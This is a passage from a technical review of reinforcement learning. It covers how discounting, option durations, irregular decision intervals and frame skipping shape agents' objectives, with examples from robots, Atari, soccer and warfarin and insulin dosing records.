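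The third experiment was the only one in which the agent learned by trial and error. On a chain of states, it could go one way for a single large reward or the other way for several smaller rewards with a larger total. Each reward was available once, and a small chance of dying meant the agent couldn't collect them all. The agent had one option for each direction, and an option ended when the agent reached a reward. Without noise, agents with γ_p above γ_r quickly found the better direction, even when γ_r was very low. When rewards were noisy and the agent sometimes got stuck in place, a medium γ_r and a high γ_p worked best. Changing γ_d made no qualitative difference, so the reported results use γ_d = 1. They therefore support weaker discounting of an option's duration more than they support discounting per decision.

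### What happens when only decisions cost time

None of these experiments tested whether the agent would make the same choice if the designer divided its behaviour into options differently. The table compares four ways to reach a reward of 1, which the agent collects on arrival. The standard discount is 0.99 per step, and the other model uses γ_p = 1 and γ_d = 0.95.

| Route | Standard value | Value with one discount per decision |
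|---|---|---|
| 100 steps in one option | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| 100 steps in three options | 0.37 | 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 |
| 100 steps as single actions | 0.37 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 steps in one option | 0.00004 | 0.95 |

Splitting the same 100-step journey into three options lowers its value from 0.95 to 0.86, although the agent does the same things at the same times. The agent would rather spend 1,000 steps on one option than 100 steps on three. Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest that discounting once per option may penalize each decision and encourage an agent to discover useful long options. But a programmer who splits an option in two to make the code tidier also changes the agent's preferences.

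The weight of a reward can also jump at the end of an option. With γ_r = 0.99, a reward on the last step of a 100-step option has a weight of 0.37. If it arrives one step later, as the first reward of the next option, its weight is 0.95. The agent would therefore prefer to wait an extra step for the same reward.

Penalties inside an option cause a bigger problem. Suppose an agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or start a 1,000-step option that has a penalty of 1 point per step and leads to a reward of 110. Because γ_r discounts the penalties, their total is only about 100. The reward is worth 0.95 × 110 = 104.5, so the agent should start the option, although it will lose 1,000 points to gain 110. No single discount factor would justify this choice, because each penalty comes before the reward and would therefore have at least as much weight per point. The new model lengthens the horizon,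 but it can also give a late reward more weight than penalties that came before it.

### When all options have the same length

Most of these problems disappear if every option lasts equally long. A discount of 0.99 per 25-step option then has the same effect between options as a discount of about 0.9996 per step. The algorithm in *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach. Its high level chooses options and its low level chooses individual actions, both with a discount of 0.99 per decision. In training, options last 25 steps, or 100 in a maze task with a humanoid robot. The high level therefore has a horizon of 100 options, or 2,500 to 10,000 steps.

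The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. The algorithm rescales these losses so that the agent also loses 1 point per full option, which keeps the values at the two levels on a similar scale. The longer horizon might help the agent distinguish a near goal from a far one. For goals 500 and 600 steps away, a discount of 0.99 per step gives total discounted losses of 99.3 and 99.8 points, which are hard to tell apart. With 25-step options and a discount of 0.99 per option, the losses are 18.2 and 21.4 points.

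In tests on 11 simulated tasks, the algorithm averaged a 54% success rate, compared with 49% for the next best method. In the humanoid maze it reached 90%, and the best alternative reached 82%. Several of the competing hierarchical methods used the standard γ^k discount. But Wibault and colleagues also changed how the agent represents its options, so the comparison doesn't show how much the discount contributed. The trained agent also picks a new option at every step instead of following each one for 25 steps, so the option length affects the values it learns but not how often it decides.

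Using a separate discount for the high level is harder when durations vary. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) studies when a simplified model that merges many states into blocks can use a lower discount than the original. A lower discount would shorten the planning problem, but if some option can leave a block in a single step, the two discounts have to be equal.

### Reward per unit of time

Another approach is to drop discounting and maximise the average reward per unit of time. For a policy over options, this is the expected total reward divided by the expected total time, over a long run. *Optimal Nudging* (Uribe Muriel, Lozano and Anderson, 2015) illustrates this with a game that pays $1 for a win and −$1 for a loss. A cautious strategy always wins but takes 100 moves, so it earns $0.01 per move. A fast strategy wins only 60% of the time but takes 10 moves on average, so it earns an average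 of $0.20 per game, or $0.02 per move. The fast strategy is therefore better for someone who will keep playing, even though the cautious one is better for a single game.

The same is true of the two goals if the agent returns to its starting point after each reward and can choose again. The near goal then gives a reward of 1 every 10 steps, or 0.1 per step, and the far goal gives 2 every 100 steps, or 0.02 per step. With γ_p = 1 and γ_d = 0.95, the per-decision model wrongly favors the far goal, valuing repeated far trips at 38 and repeated near trips at 19, because it doesn't account for the extra time each far trip takes. Average reward accounts for that time, and splitting a trip into more options doesn't change the average because the trip's reward and duration stay the same.

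An agent can find the highest average reward per step by subtracting a penalty for each step and adjusting that penalty until the better trip scores zero. With a penalty of 0.05 points per step, the near trip scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the far trip scores 2 − 5 = −3. Because the near trip's score is positive, the agent can earn more than 0.05 per step, so it should raise the penalty. At 0.1, the near trip scores zero and the far trip's score is still negative, so 0.1 is the highest possible average. Uribe Muriel and colleagues use this idea to turn the problem into a short series of ordinary tasks without discounting. They fix a penalty, solve the task, and use the solution to choose the next penalty.

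Average reward has limits of its own. If reaching either goal ends the task, the average falls towards zero in both cases as time goes on, so it doesn't help the agent choose between the original 1 and 2. It also ignores any temporary gain or loss, however large, so an agent would accept a million steps without reward for a slightly higher rate afterwards. And if the agent can get trapped in different parts of the environment, the average may depend on where it starts, which complicates both the theory and the algorithms. Many methods assume that every policy eventually settles into a single set of states, but checking this assumption is NP-hard, so no known fast method always works.

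A standard discount very close to 1 ranks the goals correctly in both versions of the choice. With γ = 0.9999 per step, the one-off far goal is worth 1.98 and the near goal about 1. If the agent can repeat its trips, the near goal is worth about 1,000 and the far goal about 200. But this discount gives a horizon of 10,000 steps, and Harutyunyan and colleagues were trying to avoid the difficulty of learning over such long horizons.

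## Robots and patients observed at unequal intervals

A designer decides how long an option may last, but on a physical robot the time between decisions also depends on sensors and computing speed, and in medicine it depends on when the patient next has a test. So the length of a step may change when an engineer replaces the hardware, or from one decision to the next.

### Batches measured in seconds

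PPO collects a batch of steps, then goes through it ten times in small random portions called mini-batches, adjusting the policy after each one. Farrahi and Mahmood started from a common setting of 2,000 steps per batch and 50 per mini-batch. On their simulated reaching arm, a batch covers 32 seconds of experience when each step lasts 16 milliseconds, but only 8 seconds when each lasts 4. Their rule multiplies both sizes by the old step length divided by the new one, so each still covers the same amount of time. At 4 milliseconds, batches grow to 8,000 steps and mini-batches to 200, and PPO still makes 400 adjustments for every 32 seconds of experience.

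They also searched for the best sizes at each step length separately, trying batches of 500 to 8,000 steps.

| Step length | Best batch size | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 8,000 | 32 s |
| 8 ms | 8,000 | 64 s |
| 16 ms | 4,000 | 64 s |
| 32 ms | 2,000 | 64 s |
| 64 ms | 1,000 | 64 s |

The best batch covered 64 seconds at every step length except the shortest, where a batch that long would have needed 16,000 steps, more than the search allowed. The best mini-batches covered about 0.2 seconds at the three shortest step lengths and stayed at 12 steps, the smallest size in the search, at longer ones.

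The rule also worked on a real robot arm. Batches of 400 steps worked well at 40 milliseconds per step, when they covered 16 seconds. At 10 milliseconds per step they covered only 4 seconds, the length of a single episode, and the arm did much worse. With batches of 1,600 steps, it did as well as it had at 40 milliseconds or slightly better, averaged over five runs of 100 minutes. Both 10-millisecond versions used the same discount, because Farrahi and Mahmood's recipe for PPO converts the discount only when steps get longer. The recovery therefore came from the larger batches' effect on learning, and it doesn't show whether the discount was right.

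### A discount chosen to help learning

Farrahi and Mahmood also tested SAC (soft actor-critic), which stores past experience and learns from a sample of it after every action. For this algorithm, they adjusted only the discount. Converting the usual discount of 0.99 for 16-millisecond steps to other step lengths helped the slow agents and hurt the fast ones, as it had with PPO. They then tried 12 discounts at each step length.

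| Step length | Best discount per step | Horizon | 0.851 at 16 ms, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 0.961 | 0.10 s | 0.96 |
| 8 ms | 0.923 | 0.10 s | 0.92 |
| 16 ms | 0.851 | 0.11 s | 0.85 |
| 32 ms | 0.851 | 0.21 s | 0.72 |
| 64 ms | 0.851 | 0.43 s | 0.52 |

The conversion rule predicts the best discount almost exactly for short steps but not for long ones, where the best per-step discount stays the same. The search was coarse, however. The best values are all 0.99 raised to a power of two, so the candidates on either side of each had about half or twice its horizon.

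A horizon of a tenth of a second is very short for a task that lasts 2.4 seconds and has an undiscounted score. It probably works because moving towards the target now also helps later, so the agent loses little by ignoring the distant future and has an easier value to learn.

This suggests another reason why converting 0.99 hurt the fast agents. The discount was already too high at 16 milliseconds, and converting it to 0.9975 at 4 milliseconds moved it further from the best value of 0.961. In *Investigating Two Policy Gradient Methods Under Different Time Discretizations*, Farrahi (2021) suspected noise, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because SAC uses a different type of estimate from PPO and its fast agents also did worse.

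A second simulated task, balancing two linked poles for up to 16 seconds, needed a much longer horizon. SAC's best discount with 16-millisecond steps was 0.9987, a horizon of about 12 seconds. With 4-millisecond steps, the usual discount of 0.99 gave a horizon of only 0.4 seconds, and performance dropped. Using 0.9987 at every step length restored performance, and converting that value for each step length improved the results only slightly.

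Farrahi and Mahmood therefore recommend tuning SAC's discount at one step length first, then either keeping it or converting it. In the reaching simulation, converting the tuned discount helped at short steps and hurt at long ones. On the real arm, it helped when steps got longer. The best discount at 40 milliseconds was about 0.923, a horizon of half a second. When they changed the step to 120 milliseconds, they compared three settings over ten runs of 33 minutes:

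| Discount at 120 ms | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, the usual value | 12 s | clearly worse than at 40 ms |
| 0.923, tuned and kept | 1.6 s | modest recovery |
| 0.786, tuned and converted | 0.6 s | almost full recovery |

The results for long steps thus differ between the simulation and the real arm. Only three discounts were tested at 120 milliseconds, so a different one could still be best for the real arm.

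*Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025), a study of simulated walking, also fixes the horizon in seconds. It chooses a 2-second horizon from preliminary experiments, then sets the discount to 0.975 at 20 actions a second and 0.83 at 3 actions a second. Farrahi and Mahmood's results support tuning the horizon before converting it to a discount, but a single horizon may not suit every control frequency.

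### When the reward comes at the end of the interval

Even a robot with a fixed control frequency can have uneven timing. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a walking robot that keeps its time steps equal by adjusting the wait between sending motor commands and reading the sensors. The time from an action to its observed result therefore varies. On other robots, a communication error can lengthen the whole time step.

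Uneven steps matter because of the mismatch that De Asis and Sutton found in the standard return. If the intervals last Δ₁, Δ₂, Δ₃, … seconds, the standard return with the usual conversions is

G = R₁Δ₁ + γ^Δ₁ · R₂Δ₂ + γ^(Δ₁+Δ₂) · R₃Δ₃ + …

Here γ is the discount per second, and R₁ is the reward rate that the robot measures at the end of the first interval. De Asis and Sutton take the discount from the end of the interval too:

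G = γ^Δ₁ · R₁Δ₁ + γ^(Δ₁+Δ₂) · R₂Δ₂ + γ^(Δ₁+Δ₂+Δ₃) · R₃Δ₃ + …

The corrected return multiplies each term by γ raised to the length of that term's interval. This makes no difference to decisions if all intervals are equal, but if they vary, the standard return gives too much weight to rewards that follow long intervals. With a discount of 0.25 per second, it gives a reward 1.06 times its corrected weight after a 40-millisecond interval and 4 times its corrected weight after a one-second interval.

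Suppose a robot earns a steady 1 point per second for one second. The table shows the value of that second with 25 measurements and with only one.

| Calculation | 25 intervals of 40 ms | One interval of 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Exact integral | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Standard return | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Corrected return | 0.53 | 0.25 |

When the robot takes only one measurement in a second, the standard return almost doubles that second's value. The corrected return is too low, but its error is smaller because an exponential curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. The curve's average over an interval is therefore closer to its final value than to its initial one. De Asis and Sutton suggest using the exact integral of the discount in future work.

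They compared the two returns on a million random signals made of waves and a million made of bell-shaped curves. The standard return had the larger error at every setting, whether the intervals were equal or random. The difference shrank as γ approached 1, where the two formulas become identical.

### A servo arm with occasional long delays

De Asis and Sutton then tested whether the correction improves control. They simulated a small servo motor that had to turn an arm to a target angle within 4 seconds. The intervals between decisions averaged 40, 80 or 120 milliseconds and varied randomly by about 10 milliseconds. To imitate communication failures, 1% of the intervals lasted about a second. When the average was 40 milliseconds, these delays made up about a fifth of the total time.

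De Asis and Sutton used REINFORCE, a simple learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when good rewards follow them. They trained it with each return for 25 simulated minutes, repeated this 100 times, and scored both versions on a finely computed integral of the reward. Because the corrected rewards are smaller, which has the same effect as a lower learning rate, they tried a range of learning rates and compared the two versions at their best settings. After this tuning, the corrected return never did worse and in some cases did significantly better.

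The correction's advantage grew as the average interval got longer. Interval variation alone doesn't explain this, because a 10-millisecond difference between two intervals changes their relative weights by about 1.4% regardless of the average. The long delays don't seem to be the cause either, since smaller experiments suggested they had little effect on the conclusions. The experiment supports using the correction, but part of its benefit remains unexplained.

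### Treatments that last from one visit to the next

In medical records, the intervals are longer and vary much more. Warfarin slows blood clotting to prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, but too much can cause serious bleeding. Doctors adjust the dose to keep the result of a blood test, the international normalised ratio (INR), between 2 and 3. In the clinical-trial records used in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022), visits were one day to three months apart, with an average of 23 days.

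Suppose a program treats each visit as one step, with a discount of 0.99 and a reward of 1 if the INR is in range at the next visit. One patient stays in range for 30 days between two visits and earns 1 point. Another also stays in range for 30 days but visits every two days and earns about 14. If the reward and discount applied per day, both would earn 26. The program also weights what happens after the first patient's 30 days by 0.99, when daily discounting would give 0.74. It therefore undervalues the time a long-lasting treatment keeps the patient healthy and overvalues what comes later.

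Fatemi and colleagues instead treat a dose as an option that lasts until the next visit. A follow-up study, *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* (Petch, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a dose increase on day 5 followed by "no change" on days 6 to 9, with the next visit on day 10. The learning algorithm uses the standard discounting for options, so each record must include the option's length and the total discounted reward during it.

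Nobody measures the INR between visits, so Fatemi and colleagues assume that it changes in a straight line, which is an established method in warfarin research. If it rises from 1.6 to 2.8 over 12 days, it is in range on 9 of them, and each of those 9 days adds a point to the reward. These estimates affect only the reward. The program learns only from patient states and doses recorded at visits.

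Fatemi and colleagues made this change to three algorithms. SDQN is based on DQN, and SDDQN is based on a variant of DQN that reduces overestimated values. The third, SBCQ, also ignores treatments that doctors would rarely have chosen in the same situation. This is useful in offline learning, where the program learns only from existing records and can't try a treatment to find out whether its estimated value is too high.

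### What the grid and the warfarin records test

In a small grid world used to test the change in discounting, the agent earned 10 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for crossing the third row anywhere but in the rightmost column. Its moves covered one, two or four squares depending on where it was, and the discount was 0.9 per square. For all three algorithms, the version that discounted once per move learned to take the penalty, while the semi-Markov version learned the best route.

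Suppose both routes are 12 squares long, but the one with the penalty takes four moves and the other takes eight. Discounting once per move makes the goal worth 6.6 by the first route and 4.3 by the second, so accepting a penalty of 1 looks worthwhile. Discounting per square makes the goal worth 2.8 by both routes, so the agent should avoid the penalty. The agents that chose the wrong route had learned well, but they had learned to maximize reward discounted per move instead of per square.

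The warfarin experiment used data from 28,444 patients, with an average of 27 decisions each over about 600 days. Fatemi and colleagues compared SBCQ with an ordinary version that divided every record into one-day steps and filled in the missing days. The ordinary version mostly recommended keeping the dose the same. SBCQ's recommendations were closer to the doctors' decisions and tended slightly toward higher doses.

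The artificial decisions caused this failure, not a wrong objective, since one-day steps give the discount and reward the right units. With 23 days between visits, at least 22 of every 23 daily records are "no change", even if the doctor changed the dose at every visit. An algorithm that ignores rare treatments will then tend to ignore dose changes. Fatemi and colleagues also tried adding the elapsed time to the patient's state, but training barely converged because the data became too sparse.

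SBCQ overestimated returns by nearly ten times less than SDDQN. Both algorithms account for irregular timing, so this improvement comes from ignoring rare treatments.

Petch and colleagues trained the same kind of model on 22,502 patients and tested it on 5,730 patients from a separate trial. They compared clinics by how closely their doses matched the model's recommendations. For each 10% increase in agreement, patients' time in the target range was 6.8 percentage points higher, and their rate of strokes, other clots and major bleeding was 11% lower. For a simple set of dosing rules, the corresponding differences were almost as large, at 6.1 points and 10%. Clinics whose doses matched the model's more closely might just have provided better care, but their patients on a different drug didn't clearly do better. The study was retrospective, so it doesn't show what would happen if doctors followed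 the model.

### Records forced onto a regular timetable

Most medical studies avoid irregular timing by dividing records into equal periods. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that 43 did this, while only one explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared time steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Most earlier work had used 4-hour steps. Steps of 1 and 2 hours gave the best and most stable results with one of their two training methods. They report a single training discount of 0.99 per step. If they used it for every step size, a reward for survival 80 hours away had a weight of about 0.45 with one-hour steps and 0.90 with eight-hour steps, so the comparison mixed the effect of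 finer data with a change in the objective.

Frost and colleagues avoided this problem by using semi-Markov discounting throughout. They first looked at real records of insulin treatment in intensive care. A nurse may measure high blood sugar and raise the insulin dose an hour later. To keep a program from using future data, the recommended method pairs each treatment with measurements from the previous period. But if the measurement and the dose change fall in the same period, the high blood sugar looks like a result of the extra insulin. This happened to more than 70% of such pairs.

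The next trial used 30 virtual diabetes patients, with random intervals between decisions. Three algorithms learned from the original data and from versions with 10-minute, 2-hour and 4-hour periods. With 4-hour periods, all three did worse than the simulated clinician who had produced the data, and up to 60% worse than the same algorithms trained on the original timing. The usual retrospective evaluation did not reveal the problem when it used the 2-hour or 4-hour data, because it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as those the agents achieved.

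The 10-minute version didn't average away any measurements, and retrospective evaluation was fairly accurate, but the agents still generally did worse than with the original timing. Frost and colleagues suggest that these agents learned to expect a chance to change the insulin dose every 10 minutes. When the next decision came hours later, a dose meant for 10 minutes continued for much longer. Converting the discount can't correct this difference in what the agent is able to do.

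The virtual trial drew its intervals at random, regardless of the patient's condition, whereas hospital staff often check unstable patients sooner. Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, kept the original timing of 376,310 insulin decisions for 12,209 patients and compared a discount of 0.95 per decision with one of 0.999 per minute. The two discounts are equal when decisions are about 51 minutes apart, but over a four-hour gap the first is still 0.95 while the second falls to 0.79. Policies trained with the two discounts had different estimated returns. In both versions, the reward came once per blood-sugar measurement, so a patient checked hourly contributed four times as many rewards as one with the same blood sugar checked every four hours. So even with a per-minute discount, the timing of the checks affects how much each hour of a patient's health counts.

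## Agents that choose how often to act

A program can choose how long to repeat an action before it looks again. The simplest programs use a fixed pace. Agents that learn to play Atari 2600 games usually choose an action every few frames and repeat it in between, a practice called frame skipping. The most common skip is four frames, according to *Go-Explore* (2019), a paper on Atari games with hard-to-find rewards. At 60 frames a second, this gives 15 decisions a second.

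### What frame skipping does to rewards and discounts

The software has to turn the rewards from four frames into one number. It can add them, keep only the last frame's reward, or add them and clip the total at 1 point per decision.

| Rewards during the four frames | Sum | Last frame only | Sum clipped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point on every frame | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 point on the second frame | 1 | 0 | 1 |
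| 4 points on the last frame | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Only summing the rewards from every frame in a decision keeps the original objective. If the software keeps only the last frame's reward, the agent should try to score on that frame. If the software clips the sum, four points in one decision count no more than one, so the agent should spread its points over several decisions. With clipping, the agent can earn at most 15 points a second with a skip of 4, and at most one point every three seconds with a skip of 180.

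The discount needs converting too. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard discounting for options, γ^d after a skip of d frames, and proves that the value of a fixed policy then doesn't depend on d. If a designer keeps a discount of 0.99 per decision, the horizon is 6.7 seconds with a skip of 4 and five minutes with a skip of 180. Even "0.99 per frame" is ambiguous. *Go-Explore* points out that some papers count every frame the game produces, while others count only the frames the agent acts on, usually a quarter as many.

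### Why repeating actions can help

Designers first skipped frames to save computing time. Researchers later found that longer skips could also raise scores, and in some games skips of up to 180 frames, or three seconds, worked well. The best skip depends on the game. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) reports slightly lower scores in Breakout with a skip of 8 than with 4, and omits a skip of 30 because earlier work had found it disastrous. In Seaquest, one network scored 2,064 with a skip of 8 and 2,093 with 30, while a larger network scored 2,284 with 8 and 2,044 with 30.

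Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between control and learning. They define a task's price of inertia, Δ, as the most an agent can lose by taking an action twice in a row instead of once, if it acts perfectly afterwards. Repeating every action d times then lowers the best achievable value by at most

Δ · (1 − γ^(d−1)) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ^d)]

With γ = 0.99, this is about 50Δ for d = 2, 75Δ for d = 4 and almost 100Δ for d = 180. In the worst case, the first repeat therefore causes about half of the possible loss.

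Repeating actions also limits the loss caused by errors in Q. If the agent's estimates are wrong by up to ε, following them can lower its return by up to 2εγ/(1−γ), or 198ε at γ = 0.99. When each action lasts four frames, γ⁴ replaces γ and the limit falls to about 49ε, because the agent has a quarter as many chances to choose badly. In a grid with pits to avoid, longer repeats always lowered the best possible score, but an agent that had to learn Q did best with some repetition.

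A soccer experiment separates these effects. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues trained a defender that earned 1 point at the end of an episode if the other team hadn't scored, with no discounting. The repeat length therefore couldn't change which outcomes earned more reward, and could only reduce the defender's control. The defender barely improved on random play when it made a new decision at every step, but when it repeated each decision 32 times, it outperformed a defender from a team that had won the RoboCup competition. Part of the benefit came from exploration, since random play succeeded in 15% of episodes with 128 repeats and 10% without repetition.

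Lowering the discount factor γ also shortens the horizon in steps, but it changes the objective. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm as fast as possible, lowering γ from 1 to 0.99 cut the time to finish from about 107 steps to 96. Keeping γ at 1 and repeating each action five times worked better. The best combination was repeating each action three times with γ = 0.999, so on this task a little discounting helped learning even though it changed the objective.

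*Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* tested action repetition on recorded data. Its algorithm learned a separate policy for each repeat length k from the same records, with a discount of γ^k. In Cartpole, the return was 170 without repetition, 240 with four repeats and 10 with eight, when the agent could no longer keep the pole up. In a trading task, repeating actions helped when there were few records, but choosing an action at every step was best when there were many. This suggests that repetition helped by making learning easier, because more data can't restore lost control or correct a changed objective.

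Using one pace for a whole task is a compromise, since a defender, for example, may need to react quickly only near the ball. But in experiments by Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues, a defender that chose in each state how long to repeat its action did worse than one that always repeated it for 32 steps. Adding a penalty for changing actions did not help appreciably.

### A fee for ending an option

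Penalties for new decisions have worked better for agents that learn their own options. Without a penalty, these agents tend to end every option after one step. Ending early fits their objective, because choosing again has no penalty and, if the agent chooses well, can't be worse than continuing. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) therefore applies a penalty η, called the deliberation cost, whenever an option ends. The agent should then end an option only if choosing again is worth at least η more than continuing.

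Longer options spread this penalty over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, the penalty averages (1 − γκ)η per step. With η = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the average is 0.02 for an option that always ends after one step and about 0.002 for one that continues 90% of the time.

In Amidar, an Atari game played on a grid of paths, agents that were penalized for switching options kept the same option along a path and switched mainly at intersections. The table shows final scores in four games.

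| Fee | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

In Asterix, the score was 8,700 with a fee of 0.025 per decision and 2,450 with a fee of 0.03. The drop suggests that at the higher fee the agents had begun to stick with their choices too long. A fee can't raise the best possible game score, so the gains from charging one must come from better learning. In these runs, the agents considered only the immediate fee when making each decision. Harb and colleagues also tried discounting future fees like other rewards, which gave less regular results.

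The right penalty depends on the size of the rewards, since 0.02 matters less in a game where every decision is worth thousands of points. It also depends on the frame skip. These agents repeated each action for four frames, so one that ended its option at every opportunity received 15 penalties a second, compared with up to 60 without frame skipping.

### Turning a query limit into a fee

A designer may find it easier to say how often a robot should make decisions than to choose a fee. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2025), in *TARC*, take this approach. Each time the robot queries its policy, the policy returns an action and the number of steps to hold it, up to a fixed maximum. The robot's objective is to

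maximise E[Σ γ^t · r_t], subject to E[Σ γ^t · q_t] ≤ K/(1 − γ)

Here q_t is 1 if the robot queries its policy at step t and 0 if it doesn't. A robot that queries at every step has a discounted query count of 1/(1−γ), so K is the share of that maximum the robot may use. Early queries count more than late ones. With γ = 0.97 per step, which TARC used for a four-legged robot at 50 time steps a second, the first two seconds account for 95% of the total weight.

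To solve this problem, TARC puts a price λ on exceeding the limit, a standard technique that gives the Lagrangian:

E[Σ γ^t · r_t] − λ · (E[Σ γ^t · q_t] − K/(1 − γ))

For a given λ, the term λK/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Dropping it leaves E[Σ γ^t(r_t − λq_t)], in which the limit on queries is replaced by a discounted penalty of λ for each query. Apart from this penalty, an action held for several steps is discounted like any option.

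The designer can fix the penalty λ or let the algorithm adjust it. The algorithm raises λ when the robot exceeds its query budget and lowers it, but never below zero, when the robot is under budget. In simulation, the four-legged Unitree Go1 kept close to budgets from 0.3 to 0.7, with an average deviation below 5%. At budgets of 0.6 and above, it earned about as much reward as a controller that acted at every step, but at 0.3 and 0.4 it earned less.

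### A walking robot and a drifting car

For the real robots, Sukhija and colleagues used fixed fees. With a fee of 0.005, the Go1 queried its policy 365 times per 1,000 steps, or about 18 times a second. Even before the fee was subtracted, it earned more task reward than a controller that acted 50 times a second. When the robot stood still, it queried about 17 times a second. When someone pushed it, the query rate rose to 50 times a second, then fell again once the robot was stable.

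The Go1's advantage could come from choosing the right moments to act or just from acting less often. In simulation, a controller fixed at 20 actions a second earned an average reward similar to TARC's, but its results ranged from 21.5 to 31.7 across training runs, while TARC's ranged from 29.7 to 30.6. Sukhija and colleagues attribute TARC's consistency to better timing, but the discount could also have contributed. They kept hyperparameters the same for all agents. If these included a discount of 0.97 per step, the fixed controller had a horizon of about 1.7 seconds, compared with about 0.7 seconds for TARC.

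The second robot was a small radio-controlled car that had to turn around and park, usually by drifting. It could act up to 30 times a second. TARC earned about the same reward as a controller that always acted at that rate, and its throttle commands changed by 21% less in total. But in simulation, controllers with a fixed lower rate did about as well as TARC, so the car gained little from varying its pace. The fee hardly affected TARC's query rate, which depended on how long the car was allowed to hold an action. TARC made 10 queries a second when the longest hold allowed was four steps, and 4 a second when it was ten.

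Querying less often saves more computation when each query runs a large model. Sukhija and colleagues also tested TARC with π₀, a large model that takes images and instructions and outputs up to 50 robot actions at a time. TARC chose how many of these actions to carry out before querying the model again. In a simulated pick-and-place task, it carried out an average of 32 actions per query, compared with 20 in the usual setup. Its success rate was similar, and it ran the model about 38% fewer times. Carrying out a fixed 32 actions per query was less successful, though each success rate came from only ten attempts per trained policy.

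### The same budget at a different base rate

A budget of K = 0.2, or 20% of steps, allows 10 queries a second when the robot runs at 50 steps a second, and 20 when it runs at 100. To keep the limit at 10 queries a second at the faster rate, the designer has to halve K to 0.1. The longest hold also has to double, from five steps to ten, to stay at 100 milliseconds. Even with both changes, the faster robot has more control, because it can time its queries more precisely and make several in quick succession in an emergency.

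A fixed fee works differently, because it is a one-off reward. If the designer multiplied the rate rewards by the step length, a fee of 0.005 per query can stay the same at both base rates. If the rate rewards are still per step, their total per second doubles at 100 steps a second, so the fee matters half as much and the robot should query more often. A framework that multiplies every reward by the step length, including the fee, also halves the fee's weight relative to the rate rewards.

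When the algorithm sets the fee itself, it can correct for the scale of the rewards. If all the task rewards double, doubling the fee restores the trade-off and keeps the robot within its budget. But the algorithm can't detect that K should have been 0.1 instead of 0.2.

### When agents hold an action too long

Sometimes an agent should hold an action longer because each query carries a penalty. If each query uses battery power, saving that power may justify slightly worse movement. But if the designer added the penalty only to help the agent learn, or set it too high, the agent may keep an action when the designer would want it to switch.

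On the Go1, a penalty of 0.001 or less per query didn't reduce the query rate, 0.005 reduced it without hurting performance, and 0.05 or more made the task reward collapse. A good run earned about 30 points over 1,000 steps. At 0.05 per query, 365 queries would subtract about 18 points, so a robot that walked well with that many queries would still have netted about 12. The collapse may therefore be partly a learning problem. A robot that can't walk yet earns little but is penalized for every query, so if a fall ends the episode, it may learn to fall early. Sukhija and colleagues recommend trying a range of penalties and choosing the largest one that doesn't reduce the task reward.

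Long holds can also look safer in simulation than they are. When the car could hold an action for up to ten steps, or about 330 milliseconds, it did well in simulation but much worse in reality, where small errors built up before it could correct them. With a maximum of four or five steps, the difference between simulation and reality was negligible. A cap on the hold also limits how long the robot can go without responding to a push, because it can't detect the push until its next query. TARC has no separate safety rule to trigger an early query.

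The fee can also adapt. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) sets it to the value of the current option minus the value of the best alternative, or to zero if the alternative is at least as good. Suppose the current option is worth 10 and the best alternative 8, so the fee for stopping is 2. If the goal then moves and the current option's value drops to 3, the fee becomes zero and the agent can switch. A fixed fee of 6 would have prevented the switch, even though switching gains 5 in value.

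If the agent knew all the values exactly, this adaptive fee would never penalise a switch to something better, so it wouldn't change the best policy. This makes it suitable for helping an agent learn, but not for representing real resource use, such as battery drain. The agent can't learn the fee by maximising its own return, because its return is always highest when the fee is zero. Ammoura and colleagues therefore train the fee separately to match the difference in values.

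The experiments compared the adaptive penalty with a fixed penalty and with one that depends on how long an option has lasted. In a grid of four rooms, options lasted 27 steps on average with the duration-based penalty, but the agent took 69 steps to reach its goal, compared with 27 without any penalty. With the adaptive penalty, options lasted 3 steps and the agent reached its goal in 19. In a second task, the agent steered a ball around obstacles, and the goal moved after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, the success rate was 52% with the adaptive penalty, 18% with the fixed penalty and 15% with the duration-based penalty. Results varied widely across the ten runs of each method, and all the agents eventually recovered.

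### Slower decisions with nearly the same objective

A table-tennis experiment shows what an agent loses by deciding less often when its objective hardly changes. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping*, Richter, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm with eight joints to return balls. The agent made a decision every 32 milliseconds (about 31 a second) in one version and every 128 milliseconds (about 8 a second) in the other. Between decisions, the arm followed a planned movement without correcting it.

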